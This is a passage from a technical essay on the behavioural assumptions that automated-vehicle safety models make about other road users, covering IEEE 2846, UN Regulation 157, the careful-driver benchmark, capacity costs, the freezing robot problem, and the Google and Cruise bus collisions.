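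The overview describes seven driving scenarios. In each, the developer must set limits on the movements of other road users that could bring them closer to the ego vehicle.

| Scenario | Examples of what the developer must limit |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | their hardest braking |
| Driving next to someone | their sideways speed and acceleration, response time |
| Driving between two road users | the follower's acceleration, weakest braking and response time |
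| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | their speed, how quickly they turn, response time |
| Someone approaching head-on | their acceleration, weakest braking and drift within the lane |
| A junction with a clear view | braking, how quickly others turn, response time |
| A junction with hidden road users | braking, forward and sideways acceleration, how quickly others turn |

The assumptions about braking must include an upper limit for the car in front, which is most dangerous when it brakes hard, and a lower limit for the car behind, which is most dangerous when it barely brakes.

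The standard does not supply the values. A developer must assume some limit on the lead car's braking, but may choose 3 m/s² or 10 m/s² if it can justify the choice. IEEE also suggests ways to check that a model uses the required assumptions, from mathematical proof to road tests, but sets no pass mark. The IEEE working group says that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. If the sensors report a gap of 40 m when the actual gap is 35 m, the vehicle may be too close even though its assumption about braking is correct.

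Developers can find published support for a wide range of assumed pedestrian speeds. The working group reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. Several give average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s, but one entry for people running across a junction has a maximum of 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest recorded sprinter. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes 1.7 s to stop. In that time, a pedestrian covers 2.5 m at the lowest of these speeds and 21 m at the highest.

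The companies that build automated vehicles have a large say in the standard. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight active voting members, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as observers.

### Help with choosing the values

In April 2025, IEEE published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, which advises developers on choosing the values. According to IEEE (2025), it helps them find values that suit the situation, update those values as the situation develops and test whether they are good enough. For example, a developer might assume a higher speed for a pedestrian who has started to run than for one standing at a bus stop.

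Developers test the values by examining the results they produce in the safety model. In the car-following example, they could start with a braking limit of 8 m/s² for the lead car, calculate the resulting gap of 39.1 m, and check whether a vehicle that keeps this gap meets their targets for safety and traffic flow. Developers choose these targets themselves. The document is a recommendation, so they can comply with IEEE 2846 without following it.

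An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds scenarios and types of road user. In May 2026, the working group reported that the approved draft was on sale and that the formal version would follow in the summer. Like the original standard, the amendment requires a minimum set of assumptions and excludes perception and prediction errors.

### Limits from three hours of traffic

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to estimate the missing values from recorded traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The video shows 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their program treated each car in turn as the ego vehicle, searched for four scenarios adapted from the standard and recorded how other road users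 moved. They used the most extreme value in each scenario as the limit. They left out response times, which the recordings do not contain.

| Scenario | Limit on | Cases | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a vehicle | hardest braking | 328 | 2.01 m/s² |
| Behind a cyclist | hardest braking | 132 | 2.46 m/s² |
| Behind a pedestrian | hardest braking | 3 | 0.95 m/s² |
| In front of a vehicle | weakest braking | 352 | 0.0001 m/s² |
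| Next to a cyclist | sideways speed | 73 | 0 m/s |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | speed | 1,464 | 8.24 m/s |
| Pedestrian crossing the road | sideways acceleration | 1,464 | 6.04 m/s² |

Some of these values would be dangerous as safety limits. If the lead car never brakes harder than 2.01 m/s², the ego vehicle in the car-following example needs a gap of only 1 m. It gains half a metre on the lead car during its response time and another half-metre while braking to match the lead car's speed. But if the lead driver makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the lead car at 4.5 m/s before it starts braking.

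| Assumed hardest braking of the lead car | Origin of the value | Gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 m/s² | campus recordings | 1 m |
| 8 m/s² | car-following example | 39.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | German rule cited by IEEE | 50.3 m |

The figure for weakest braking errs in the opposite direction. A driver who braked at 0.0001 m/s² would need more than 900 km to stop from 50 km/h, so a vehicle using this limit must again plan for, in effect, the hostile follower who never brakes. The drivers on the campus braked gently because they had no reason to brake harder. Like the limits that SafeCast infers from past driving, these values describe everyday traffic rather than emergencies.

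Extreme values can also come from measurement errors. A pedestrian who starts from rest and accelerates sideways at 6.04 m/s² would exceed the highest recorded sideways speed, 0.22 m/s, within a single frame of the video. That acceleration is therefore more likely a tracking error than a real movement.

A developer could keep such outliers from setting the limit by using a percentile instead of the maximum. The 99th percentile of the 328 vehicle-following cases would leave out the three with the hardest braking. If these cases are typical, an ego vehicle that follows a hundred cars a day will meet about one a day that brakes harder than it assumes. Most of these encounters will end without a collision, because the ego vehicle is rarely at the minimum gap and accelerating at that moment. But the gap matters most in the cases above the percentile. Also, five limits that each leave out 1% of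 encounters can together leave out 5%.

A new case could exceed even the recorded maximum. If it comes from the same conditions as the 328 recorded cases, the chance of this is about 1 in 329. With only three recorded cases, as for pedestrians walking in front of a car, the chance is 1 in 4. Certad and colleagues warn that the value from those three cases may not be representative. They also suggest using their limits to set up simulated tests, for which ordinary behaviour is a sensible starting point.

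### The cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does contain numbers. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. It first limited the systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, provided the system can change lanes by itself if the driver does not take over when asked.

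Under UN Regulation 157, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation specifies what this means in several situations. For example, the system must avoid hitting a lead car that brakes as hard as it can. At 60 km/h, the system must normally stay at least 26.7 m behind the lead car. With the values from the car-following example, RSS would require 17.2 m, or 20.7 m if the lead car could brake at 10 m/s². The UN distance is longer than both, but shorter than the 34.6 m required if the lead car could stop instantly. Above 60 km/h, national rules determine the minimum distance.

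The best-known number concerns a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed v_rel, which is how much faster the ego vehicle is travelling. The system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The first term comes from braking. Removing a closing speed of v_rel at 6 m/s² uses up v_rel²/(2 × 6) metres of the gap, and dividing this by v_rel turns it into a time. The 0.35 s allows for a delay before full braking.

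| Closing speed | TTC threshold | Gap at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |

The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 7.2 m in that time, so the system can detect the start of the movement when the other car is still 19 m away.

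The other car is also assumed to keep its speed along the road, so Π_O contains only one behaviour in that direction. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car doing 20 m/s cuts in 11.8 m ahead. If that car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can just avoid a collision by braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 s. If the other driver brakes at 3 m/s² from the moment the rule applies, the ego vehicle hits the car at a relative speed of about 8.6 m/s. The rule about a lead car that brakes fully does not cover this case either, because it exempts cars that have cut in closer than the minimum following distance, so only the regulation's general duties apply.

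RSS would require 70.3 m between these two cars and would hold a driver who cut in closer than that responsible for a collision. The UN rule requires the automated vehicle to avoid the collision, without assigning blame, even when the other driver cuts in much too closely, as long as the vehicle has the time specified by the formula.

When the automated vehicle itself changes lanes and its sensors detect nobody behind it in the next lane, the regulation requires it to assume there is a car at the edge of their range, travelling 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This assumed car resembles the phantoms in the Munich method. It must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come closer than the distance the automated vehicle covers in one second. If the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s on a road with a limit of 130 km/h, its sensors must therefore reach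 about 71 m behind it. The assumed car closes 6 m of that gap before it brakes and 35 m while braking, and 30 m must remain.

Governments and industry negotiated these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists among the submissions a Japanese proposal on cut-in tests and industry comments on braking thresholds, both from January 2020. Germany also explained its reasons for the cut-in requirements to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The record of that session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, shows that the terms of the formula were still under discussion.

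### The competent and careful human driver

No list of situations can be complete, so the original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) adds a general benchmark. In conditions the text does not specify, the system must reduce risks at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

This benchmark determines Π_O indirectly. If a careful driver could avoid a collision with someone who behaves in a certain way, the automated vehicle must be able to avoid it too. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, describes two models that the regulation provides for calculating which situations are preventable in three types of motorway event.

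Whether a crash counts as preventable depends on how quickly the imagined driver reacts. Suppose a car cuts in at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and a careful driver takes one second to start braking at 6 m/s². That driver needs a gap of 18.3 m to avoid a collision, while a computer that reacts in a tenth of a second needs only 9.3 m. If the car cuts in 12 m ahead, only the computer can prevent the collision, so a purely human benchmark would allow a crash that the system could have avoided. Regulation 157 guards against this by separately requiring the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

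### The wider UN rules and the British standard in late 2026

The UN has since written rules for automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle standards forum had approved them. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries with other approval systems. The United Nations (2026) notified its parties of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

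The new rules rely less on numbers than Regulation 157 does. They depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). They still use the competent and careful human driver as the general benchmark.

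Officials are still working out how to apply it. In *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the UK proposed that each manufacturer explain how it determines the level of a careful driver. A manufacturer could model a reference driver or list the behaviours expected of one. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance.

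Even the definition of "other road user" is unsettled. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to consider the proposal further.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport published a draft of these principles in June in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reported that the consultation would run until 9 September and that the final statement would go to Parliament in 2027.

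The draft lists ten principles, such as predicting hazards, behaving predictably and taking particular care around vulnerable road users. It gives no speeds, distances or braking rates. It specifies that any comparison with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules, a higher standard than the average driver.

When the previous government consulted on the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. In a separate call for evidence in 2025, some respondents considered the standard too low, given what automated vehicles can do. Others feared that a stricter one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, and one suggested that very cautious vehicles might provoke aggressive driving. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues note in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, a study for the department,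 that the standard lacks a clear definition. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for lane keeping systems, which it expects to be as proficient as a driver who would qualify for training as a driving examiner.

### Should regulators fix the values?

The main argument for fixed values is that companies would otherwise choose the assumptions used to judge their own vehicles. The gaps of 1 m and 50.3 m above come from the same formula, with only one braking limit changed. A developer who wants a vehicle to fit into dense traffic has a reason to choose a low limit, and people outside the company may never learn which limit it chose. The trade-off between safety and traffic flow also affects everyone on the road, which is a reason to have a public authority decide it, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for RSS.

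Common values also make test results comparable. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, the European Commission considers it necessary to give manufacturers and authorities specified parameters for traffic scenarios.

The main argument against fixed values is that no single value suits all roads and weather. The cut-in formula assumes braking at 6 m/s², which a car on ice cannot achieve. If the value were low enough for ice, almost any collision on a dry road would count as unavoidable. Dividing driving conditions into small sets, as Koopman and colleagues do, would help, but regulators would then have to choose many more values, with little data for some of them. Fixed values can also become outdated, and manufacturers may design for the listed cases and neglect others. For example, a vehicle could pass every test in which another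 car cuts in at constant speed and still respond badly when the other driver brakes.

The British government has rejected targets such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to show whether they meet such a target, and collision records would come too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The safety charity RoSPA adds that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences, such as those in experience or impairment. An inspector can check in an afternoon on a test track whether a vehicle follows a rule like the cut-in formula, so these objections are much weaker against that kind of rule.

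Regulation 157 combines the two approaches by fixing values for a few common dangers and using the careful driver as the benchmark for the rest. This seems better than either alone, since the fixed values prevent a manufacturer from assuming that lead cars never brake hard, and the benchmark covers situations that are not on the list. The combination works less well for city streets than for motorways, where there are fewer kinds of encounter to list.

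Regulators who want to set or inspect an assumption must also be able to find it. Some newer vehicles use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that the reasons for such a model's decisions are hard to see, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The model's designers may never have written down how hard they assume the car ahead can brake. An inspector can still test the vehicle by having another car cut in 12 m ahead at a closing speed of 10 m/s and checking whether the vehicle stops in time.

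## What cautious assumptions cost in road space and delay

Every metre that an assumption adds to the following distance is a metre of road that no other car can use. The cost shows up in lane capacity, the largest number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour. If all cars travel at speed v, in m/s, with a gap d and a length L, then

capacity = 3600 × v / (d + L)

In the car-following example, widening Π_O means raising the limit on how hard the lead car may brake. The table gives the results for cars 5 m long at 30 m/s.

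| Hardest braking assumed of the lead car | Gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 20.3 m | about 4,260 |
| 8 m/s² | 39.1 m | about 2,450 |
| 10 m/s² | 50.3 m | about 1,950 |
| no limit | 95.3 m | about 1,080 |

These figures account only for spacing. Real lanes also have lorries, slip roads and people changing lanes, so the figures are upper limits. The first is far above what any motorway carries.

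The first increases in the limit reduce traffic flow the most. Raising it from 6 to 8 m/s² cuts flow by about 1,800 vehicles an hour, and raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² cuts another 500, a fifth of the remaining flow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that developers can adjust such limits to match what each society expects.

Slower traffic is affected less, because part of the gap grows with the square of the speed. With a limit of 8 m/s², capacity peaks at 2,700 vehicles an hour when traffic moves at 16 m/s, whereas with no limit it peaks at 1,800, at only 8 m/s.

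A gap of 39.1 m is shorter than the one German drivers are taught to keep. A rule of thumb tells them to leave half their speedometer reading in metres, which is 54 m at 108 km/h and allows about 1,830 vehicles an hour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) chose its RSS values to roughly match this rule. It assumes a response time of 0.6 s, acceleration of up to 5 m/s² during that time, and the same braking limits of 6 and 8 m/s².

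The gap also depends on what the ego vehicle may do. Hasuo points out that allowing it to swerve as well as brake makes the safety condition much weaker. If the lead car stops instantly and the ego vehicle can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs one second after its response time to move 2 m sideways, about its own width. A gap of roughly 46 m is then enough, instead of 95.3 m. But the next lane must be free, which is a new assumption about other agents.

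### Waiting at a side road

Cautious assumptions cause delays at junctions. Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a main road where cars travel at 15 m/s, and it needs 5 s to get across. It may set off only if no approaching car could arrive within those 5 s. The higher the acceleration assumed for approaching cars, the longer the gap the ego vehicle must wait for.

If cars arrive at random at a rate of q per second and the ego vehicle needs a gap of T seconds, a standard formula gives the average wait:

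average wait = (e^(qT) − 1 − qT) / q

| Assumed of approaching cars | Clear distance needed | T | Wait at 600 cars an hour | Wait at 1,200 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| they keep their speed | 75 m | 5 s | 2.8 s | 8 s |
| they accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | 100 m | 6.7 s | 5.6 s | 18 s |
| they accelerate at up to 4 m/s² | 125 m | 8.3 s | 9.7 s | 37 s |
| up to 4 m/s², but never above 18 m/s | 89 m | 5.9 s | 4.2 s | 13 s |

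The wait grows exponentially with T, so an assumption that adds little delay on a quiet road can add a great deal on a busy one. The last row caps speeds at 20% above a limit of 15 m/s, as the Munich group's default settings do. On the busy road, this saves 24 s per crossing by excluding only cars that speed heavily. Cars rarely arrive quite at random, particularly near traffic lights, so the waits are only a guide.

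Real automated cars leave more time at junctions than human drivers do. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,609 encounters at American junctions with stop signs on every approach, using recordings published by Waymo and by Lyft's former self-driving programme. It measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths meet and the second arriving there. In all the encounters discussed below, a human driver went first.

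| Recordings | Manoeuvre | Human second | Automated car second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | crossing | 4.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Waymo | merging | 4.0 s | 4.7 s |
| Lyft | crossing | 4.7 s | 7.4 s |
| Lyft | merging | 4.6 s | 7.1 s |

The study included only encounters in which the second vehicle arrived within 10 s, so it leaves out the longest hesitations. It also does not establish why the cars were slow, since a wide Π_O, gentle acceleration and uncertain sensor readings would all have this effect.

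### Automated cars in simulated traffic

The evidence is less clear on motorways. Beigi, Li and colleagues fitted a driving model to 59 automated cars, 59 small human-driven vehicles and 59 large ones recorded on motorways around Chicago and Washington (*A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, US Federal Highway Administration poster, 2026). The fitted time gap averaged 1.53 s for the automated cars, 1.46 s for the small vehicles and 1.87 s for the large ones.

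At 25 m/s, the model gives a desired gap of 42 m for an automated car and 40 m for a small human-driven car, including the small standstill distance. With the values from the car-following example, RSS requires only 30 m at that speed. On these figures, the automated cars typically kept more distance than RSS would require, so relaxing the rule would not by itself have brought them closer together.

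Beigi and colleagues then simulated three motorway sections and found that a larger share of automated vehicles improved capacity, though they give no capacity figures. Steadier driving may explain the improvement. Closer following can hardly be the reason, because the automated cars kept slightly longer time gaps than small human-driven ones, unless the automated cars were replacing large vehicles.

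*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (November 2026) found that the difference in time gaps between automated and human followers depends on speed. At 20 and 30 m/s, automated followers settled at shorter time gaps than human ones, so adding them increased the flow. In the third speed condition, automated followers settled at longer time gaps than human ones.

An earlier study, *Vehicle automation and freeway 'pipeline' capacity*, models cars that obey the "assured clear distance ahead" standard, which the law might require. Under this standard, drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear. With the study's baseline assumptions, such cars sustain higher flows than human drivers while traffic moves freely, but slow down more sharply as the road fills up.

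Some of the lost capacity buys no safety at all. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Beigi and colleagues used and which is common in traffic research, calculates a car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where a is the maximum acceleration, v₀ the speed the driver would like to travel at, s the actual gap and s* the desired gap. A car that follows at constant speed has zero acceleration, so its gap settles at s*/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴). At 90% of the desired speed, that is 1.7 times the gap the model itself considers desirable. A desired gap of 39.1 m becomes 67 m, and capacity falls from 2,450 to about 1,500 vehicles an hour.

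A variant called IDM+ applies whichever of the two restraints is stronger instead of adding them together, so the car settles at s* itself. *Safety-Oriented Calibration and Evaluation of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Adjenughwure, Tejada and colleagues, 2024) reports that this raises capacity for reasonable time gaps from just under 1,900 vehicles an hour to 2,200. *SEIDM* (2026) also finds that a follower using the original model often accelerates at less than 0.25 m/s² even when a collision is more than 10 s away at current speeds, and argues that the resulting gaps reduce throughput. Before narrowing Π_O, a designer should therefore check whether the controller follows as closely as the safety rule already allows.

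### How many people keep a safe distance

Automated cars that keep the computed distances can stand out in traffic because many human drivers don't keep them. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) checked a safe-distance rule against 14.3 million data points from Waymo's recordings. Just over half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, and most of the others broke it only slightly. Some of the worst apparent violations were detection errors in which two vehicles seemed to overlap.

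Adjenughwure and colleagues tested whether drivers keep even their own desired following distance, as estimated by fitting the IDM to their driving. They used 3,395 episodes of car following, filmed by drones over a Dutch motorway, and 136 from a driving simulator. A driver complied at a given moment if the gap, the time gap and the speed were all within the fitted limits. Median compliance ranged from 38% to 90% of driving time, depending greatly on how hard drivers were assumed to be able to brake. Because nobody observed that braking ability, the compliance figures reflect the model's assumptions as much as the drivers' behaviour.

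In 2016, Althoff and Lösch published the most direct test of whether safe automated cars would fit into traffic, *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*. They used recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on US Highway 101, made during the morning rush in June 2005, and asked how safe each car would have been if a computer had driven it in exactly the same way but reacted faster. They assumed that human drivers take 2 s to reach full braking and computers take 0.3 s. The table shows the share of measurements in which a car was closer than the safe distance to the car ahead, leaving out cars more than five times that distance behind.

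| | Boulevard | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver, 2 s | 51.6% | 61.0% |
| Computer, 0.3 s | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Changing the computer's delay to 0.2 or 0.4 s made little difference. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance and still fit in well with existing traffic.

The conclusion also depends heavily on another assumption, which Althoff and Lösch did not vary, that both cars can brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². Two cars at the same speed then need a gap only as long as the distance the follower covers before it brakes, which is 9 m at 30 m/s. If the follower can count on only 6 m/s², as in the car-following example, the required gap triples to 27.8 m, and many more of the recorded cars would be too close. Althoff and Lösch justify equal braking by arguing that tyre grip differs little between makes on the same road in the same weather. Koopman and colleagues'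 examples of hot brakes and patchy snow suggest that two cars cannot always brake equally hard.

### The freezing robot

Beyond a certain density, extra caution can stop a vehicle. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. When the crowd is dense enough, no such path exists, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements.

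*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), following Trautman and Krause's argument, explains that a robot without a model of how people and robots cooperate can freeze even if it predicts each individual perfectly. Better predictions alone therefore may not solve the problem, even though uncertainty can make the areas that people might occupy grow until they block the way.

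For example, two people, each 60 cm wide, are walking side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide. Their centres are 1 m and 2 m from the left wall, which leaves 70 cm between each person and the nearest wall, and 40 cm between the two people. The robot is also 60 cm wide and needs 10 cm of clearance on each side, so it needs a gap of 80 cm. If it predicts with certainty that both people will walk straight on, it finds no way through. In reality, one of them would probably step 10 cm aside without thinking about it.

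In terms of the safe action set, the robot's Π_O contained only policies in which people never react to it. Shrinking Π_O to one exact path per person does not help, because the missing policies are the ones in which people make room. The remedy is to predict everyone's movements jointly, including the robot's. But the robot then relies on people to make room, as the museum robots Rhino and Minerva did if they were safe only because visitors got out of their way, which may have been the case. If the robot sets off into a 70 cm gap and the person it expects to move is looking at a phone, the robot has already used up its margin.

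Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, use a method that requires less of pedestrians. Their robot predicts where people will walk, identifies the zone where it would get stuck or be in the way, and steers around it early, with a limit on how sharply it may turn. They combined this method with a learned collision-avoidance policy and tested it in simulation and on real robots indoors. In challenging scenarios, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods and reached its goal up to 50% more often.

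Unlike a robot in a hall, a car at the end of a slip road cannot take a detour. Suppose the cars on a motorway all travel at 30 m/s and keep the RSS distance of 39.1 m. The ego vehicle, joining at the same speed, needs 39.1 m in front, 39.1 m behind and 5 m for itself, a total of about 83 m. The gaps are only 39.1 m long, so it will not find a large enough one unless somebody makes room. Assuming narrower limits on the behaviour of the car already in the lane, as in Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues' merging example, would shorten the gap needed, but the ego vehicle would then rely on that driver to stay within those limits.

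### Can caution cause a crash?

People who defend short following distances often say that a long gap invites other cars to cut in, which leaves the automated car with less room than if it had kept closer. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of a 39.1 m gap, it leaves 17 m on either side. The automated car then has to drop back by 22 m to restore its gap, which takes 11 s if it slows by 2 m/s. The delay is trivial, less than a second per cut-in. But if the new lead car brakes at 8 m/s² while the gap is still short, the automated car hits it at a relative speed of about 9 m/s.

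In Althoff and Lösch's recordings, drivers readily moved into gaps that were already too short. Just after a car merged, the human driver behind it was below the safe distance in 48% of cases on the boulevard and 79% on the highway. A computer with a 0.3 s delay would have been below its own safe distance in 11% and 14% of cases, respectively.

So cut-ins are a real hazard, and a quick reaction removes much of it. The recordings can't show whether longer gaps attract more cut-ins, because the imagined automated cars kept exactly the gaps that the human drivers had kept. Rahmani and colleagues cite a Dutch experiment with a car that only appeared to drive itself, which found that people may exploit such cars by merging abruptly in front of them. They also cite work suggesting that drivers' behaviour around automated cars depends on how much they trust the technology.

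Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) argue in *Vision Zero* that automatic emergency braking, which reaches 1.5 g in some systems, can cause a rear-end collision with the car behind. Manufacturers therefore tune these systems to brake very rarely without cause, so the systems miss some real dangers. The paper gives no count of such collisions, but it cites a finding that cars with emergency braking and collision warnings have 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The benefit of strong braking therefore has better support than the harm.

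They propose braking earlier and building up the force gradually, which is easier on the driver behind but uses more road. In the car-following example without a response time, the required gap is 18.75 m if full braking starts at once. If the ego vehicle takes one second to build up to 6 m/s², it needs 89.75 m to stop instead of 75 m, and the gap grows to 33.5 m. If it takes two seconds, the gap is 47.75 m. A designer who wants to avoid surprising the driver behind must therefore leave more room in front, which may encourage the cut-ins described above.

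For each encounter at a junction, Rahmani and colleagues calculated the highest deceleration the second vehicle would have needed to stop before the paths met. When the second driver was human, this deceleration was higher on average if an automated car had gone first.

| Recordings | Manoeuvre | Behind a human driver | Behind an automated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | crossing | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² |
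| Waymo | merging | 0.58 m/s² | 0.89 m/s² |
| Lyft | crossing | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |
| Lyft | merging | 0.59 m/s² | 0.85 m/s² |

They suggest that people brake late because they cannot tell whether the automated car is yielding or going. This is a guess, since the recordings do not show what drivers were thinking. The braking is also mild on average. UN Regulation 157 lets an automated car that changes lanes make the car behind brake at up to 3 m/s², so an increase of 0.3 m/s² in the average would matter mainly if the rare cases of hard braking rose with it.

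Cautious cars also seem to lose their turn in the recordings. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often been on course to arrive second. This happened less with Waymo cars, whose approach to the junction looked more like a human driver's. Rahmani and colleagues interpret this as people taking advantage of timid cars. The Lyft cars, which left the longest gaps, also needed to brake harder than Waymo's when they followed a human driver.

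The case against standing still rests on argument and arithmetic. If the ego vehicle stops in a lane that carries 2,450 vehicles an hour, about 41 cars arrive behind it every minute. With 3.6 m between stationary cars, the queue grows by roughly 350 m a minute. A driver approaching the end of the queue at 30 m/s needs up to 95 m to stop, and an ambulance may be stuck in the queue.

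## Two collisions with buses in which the other vehicle was misjudged

A vehicle that moves only when it is certain of a gap may wait a long time at the kerb. On 14 February 2016, a Google test car in Mountain View, California, pulled out because its software predicted that a bus would make room. The bus kept going, and the car hit the side of the bus. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit the back of a bus in San Francisco after predicting that the bus would keep moving. Nobody was hurt in either collision, and both companies explained what their software had predicted.

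### A bus that did not give way

Google described the first collision in a report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by Crowe (2016) in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident*. The car, a Lexus SUV, was in the far right-hand lane of El Camino Real and had signalled a right turn. The lane was wide enough to pass the cars queuing to go straight on, so the Lexus moved to the right-hand side of the lane. It stopped when sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path.

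When the light turned green, the queue began to pass the Lexus. After a few cars had passed, the Lexus started to move back towards the centre of the lane. The test driver saw a bus approaching in the mirror but believed it would slow down or stop. About three seconds later, the left front of the Lexus hit the right side of the bus. The Lexus was travelling at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s) and the bus at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

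The software had made the same prediction as the test driver. "We thought the bus was going to slow down," project head Chris Urmson said in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016). Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) describes footage from the bus that shows little more than a car length between it and the vehicle ahead. The transit agency concluded that its driver was not responsible, and Google accepted some responsibility because its car had moved.

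The bus could probably have stopped. At a steady 6.7 m/s, it covered 20 m in those three seconds. A driver who reacts in one second needs 14 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s², or 22 m when braking at a gentler 1.5 m/s², perhaps for the sake of standing passengers. The software therefore misjudged what the driver would choose to do.

Google then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. It also added tests, though Motor Authority reports 3,500 new tests and Fortune (2016) reports about 3,500 hours of new testing. As Google describes the change, the car will count on a bus to yield less often, but it may still count on a smaller vehicle to do so.

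### Which definitions would have stopped the Google car?

The accident report gives no distances, so the answer has to be reconstructed. The Lexus hit the side of the bus, so the front of the bus must already have reached the front of the Lexus. If each vehicle's speed was roughly constant over the last three seconds and the Lexus was 5 m long, the front of the bus was at most 15 m behind the back of the Lexus three seconds before the collision.

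With the values from the car-following example, RSS requires a car cutting in to leave a gap of 8.5 m in front of the bus, so RSS might have allowed the Lexus to start pulling out. If the bus driver takes one second to respond, may accelerate at 1 m/s² during that second and then brakes at only 3 m/s², the required gap is 17 m and RSS forbids the Lexus to enter the bus's path.

With either set of values, RSS would have stopped the Lexus before it reached the bus. The bus came within 8.5 m at least two seconds before the collision. The Lexus needed about 1.1 m of sideways space, plus a small margin, and came that close to the bus's path only a little over a second before the collision. The sideways distance therefore became unsafe last, so the Lexus had the duty to stop moving left. At 0.9 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, it could have stopped in half a metre.

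The Safety Force Field gives much the same result. If the bus must brake at 6 m/s² or harder, its claimed set extends less than 4 m ahead, so the Lexus may start to pull out but must stop before the two vehicles' claimed sets touch.

Under both definitions, the car could safely have followed the policy "start to pull out, and stop if the bus does not slow down". Its mistake was to keep going when the bus did not slow down. Urmson mentioned "some momentum", but braking from 0.9 m/s at 6 m/s² takes only 7 cm. Momentum would explain more if the Lexus had been going faster and was already braking when it hit the bus. The report does not rule this out, because it gives the speed only at contact.

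The other definitions are less helpful here:

- **Worst-case game:** A hostile bus driver could also have swerved into the Lexus while it waited at the sandbags. The definition would have ruled out pulling out, but it might have ruled out waiting too.
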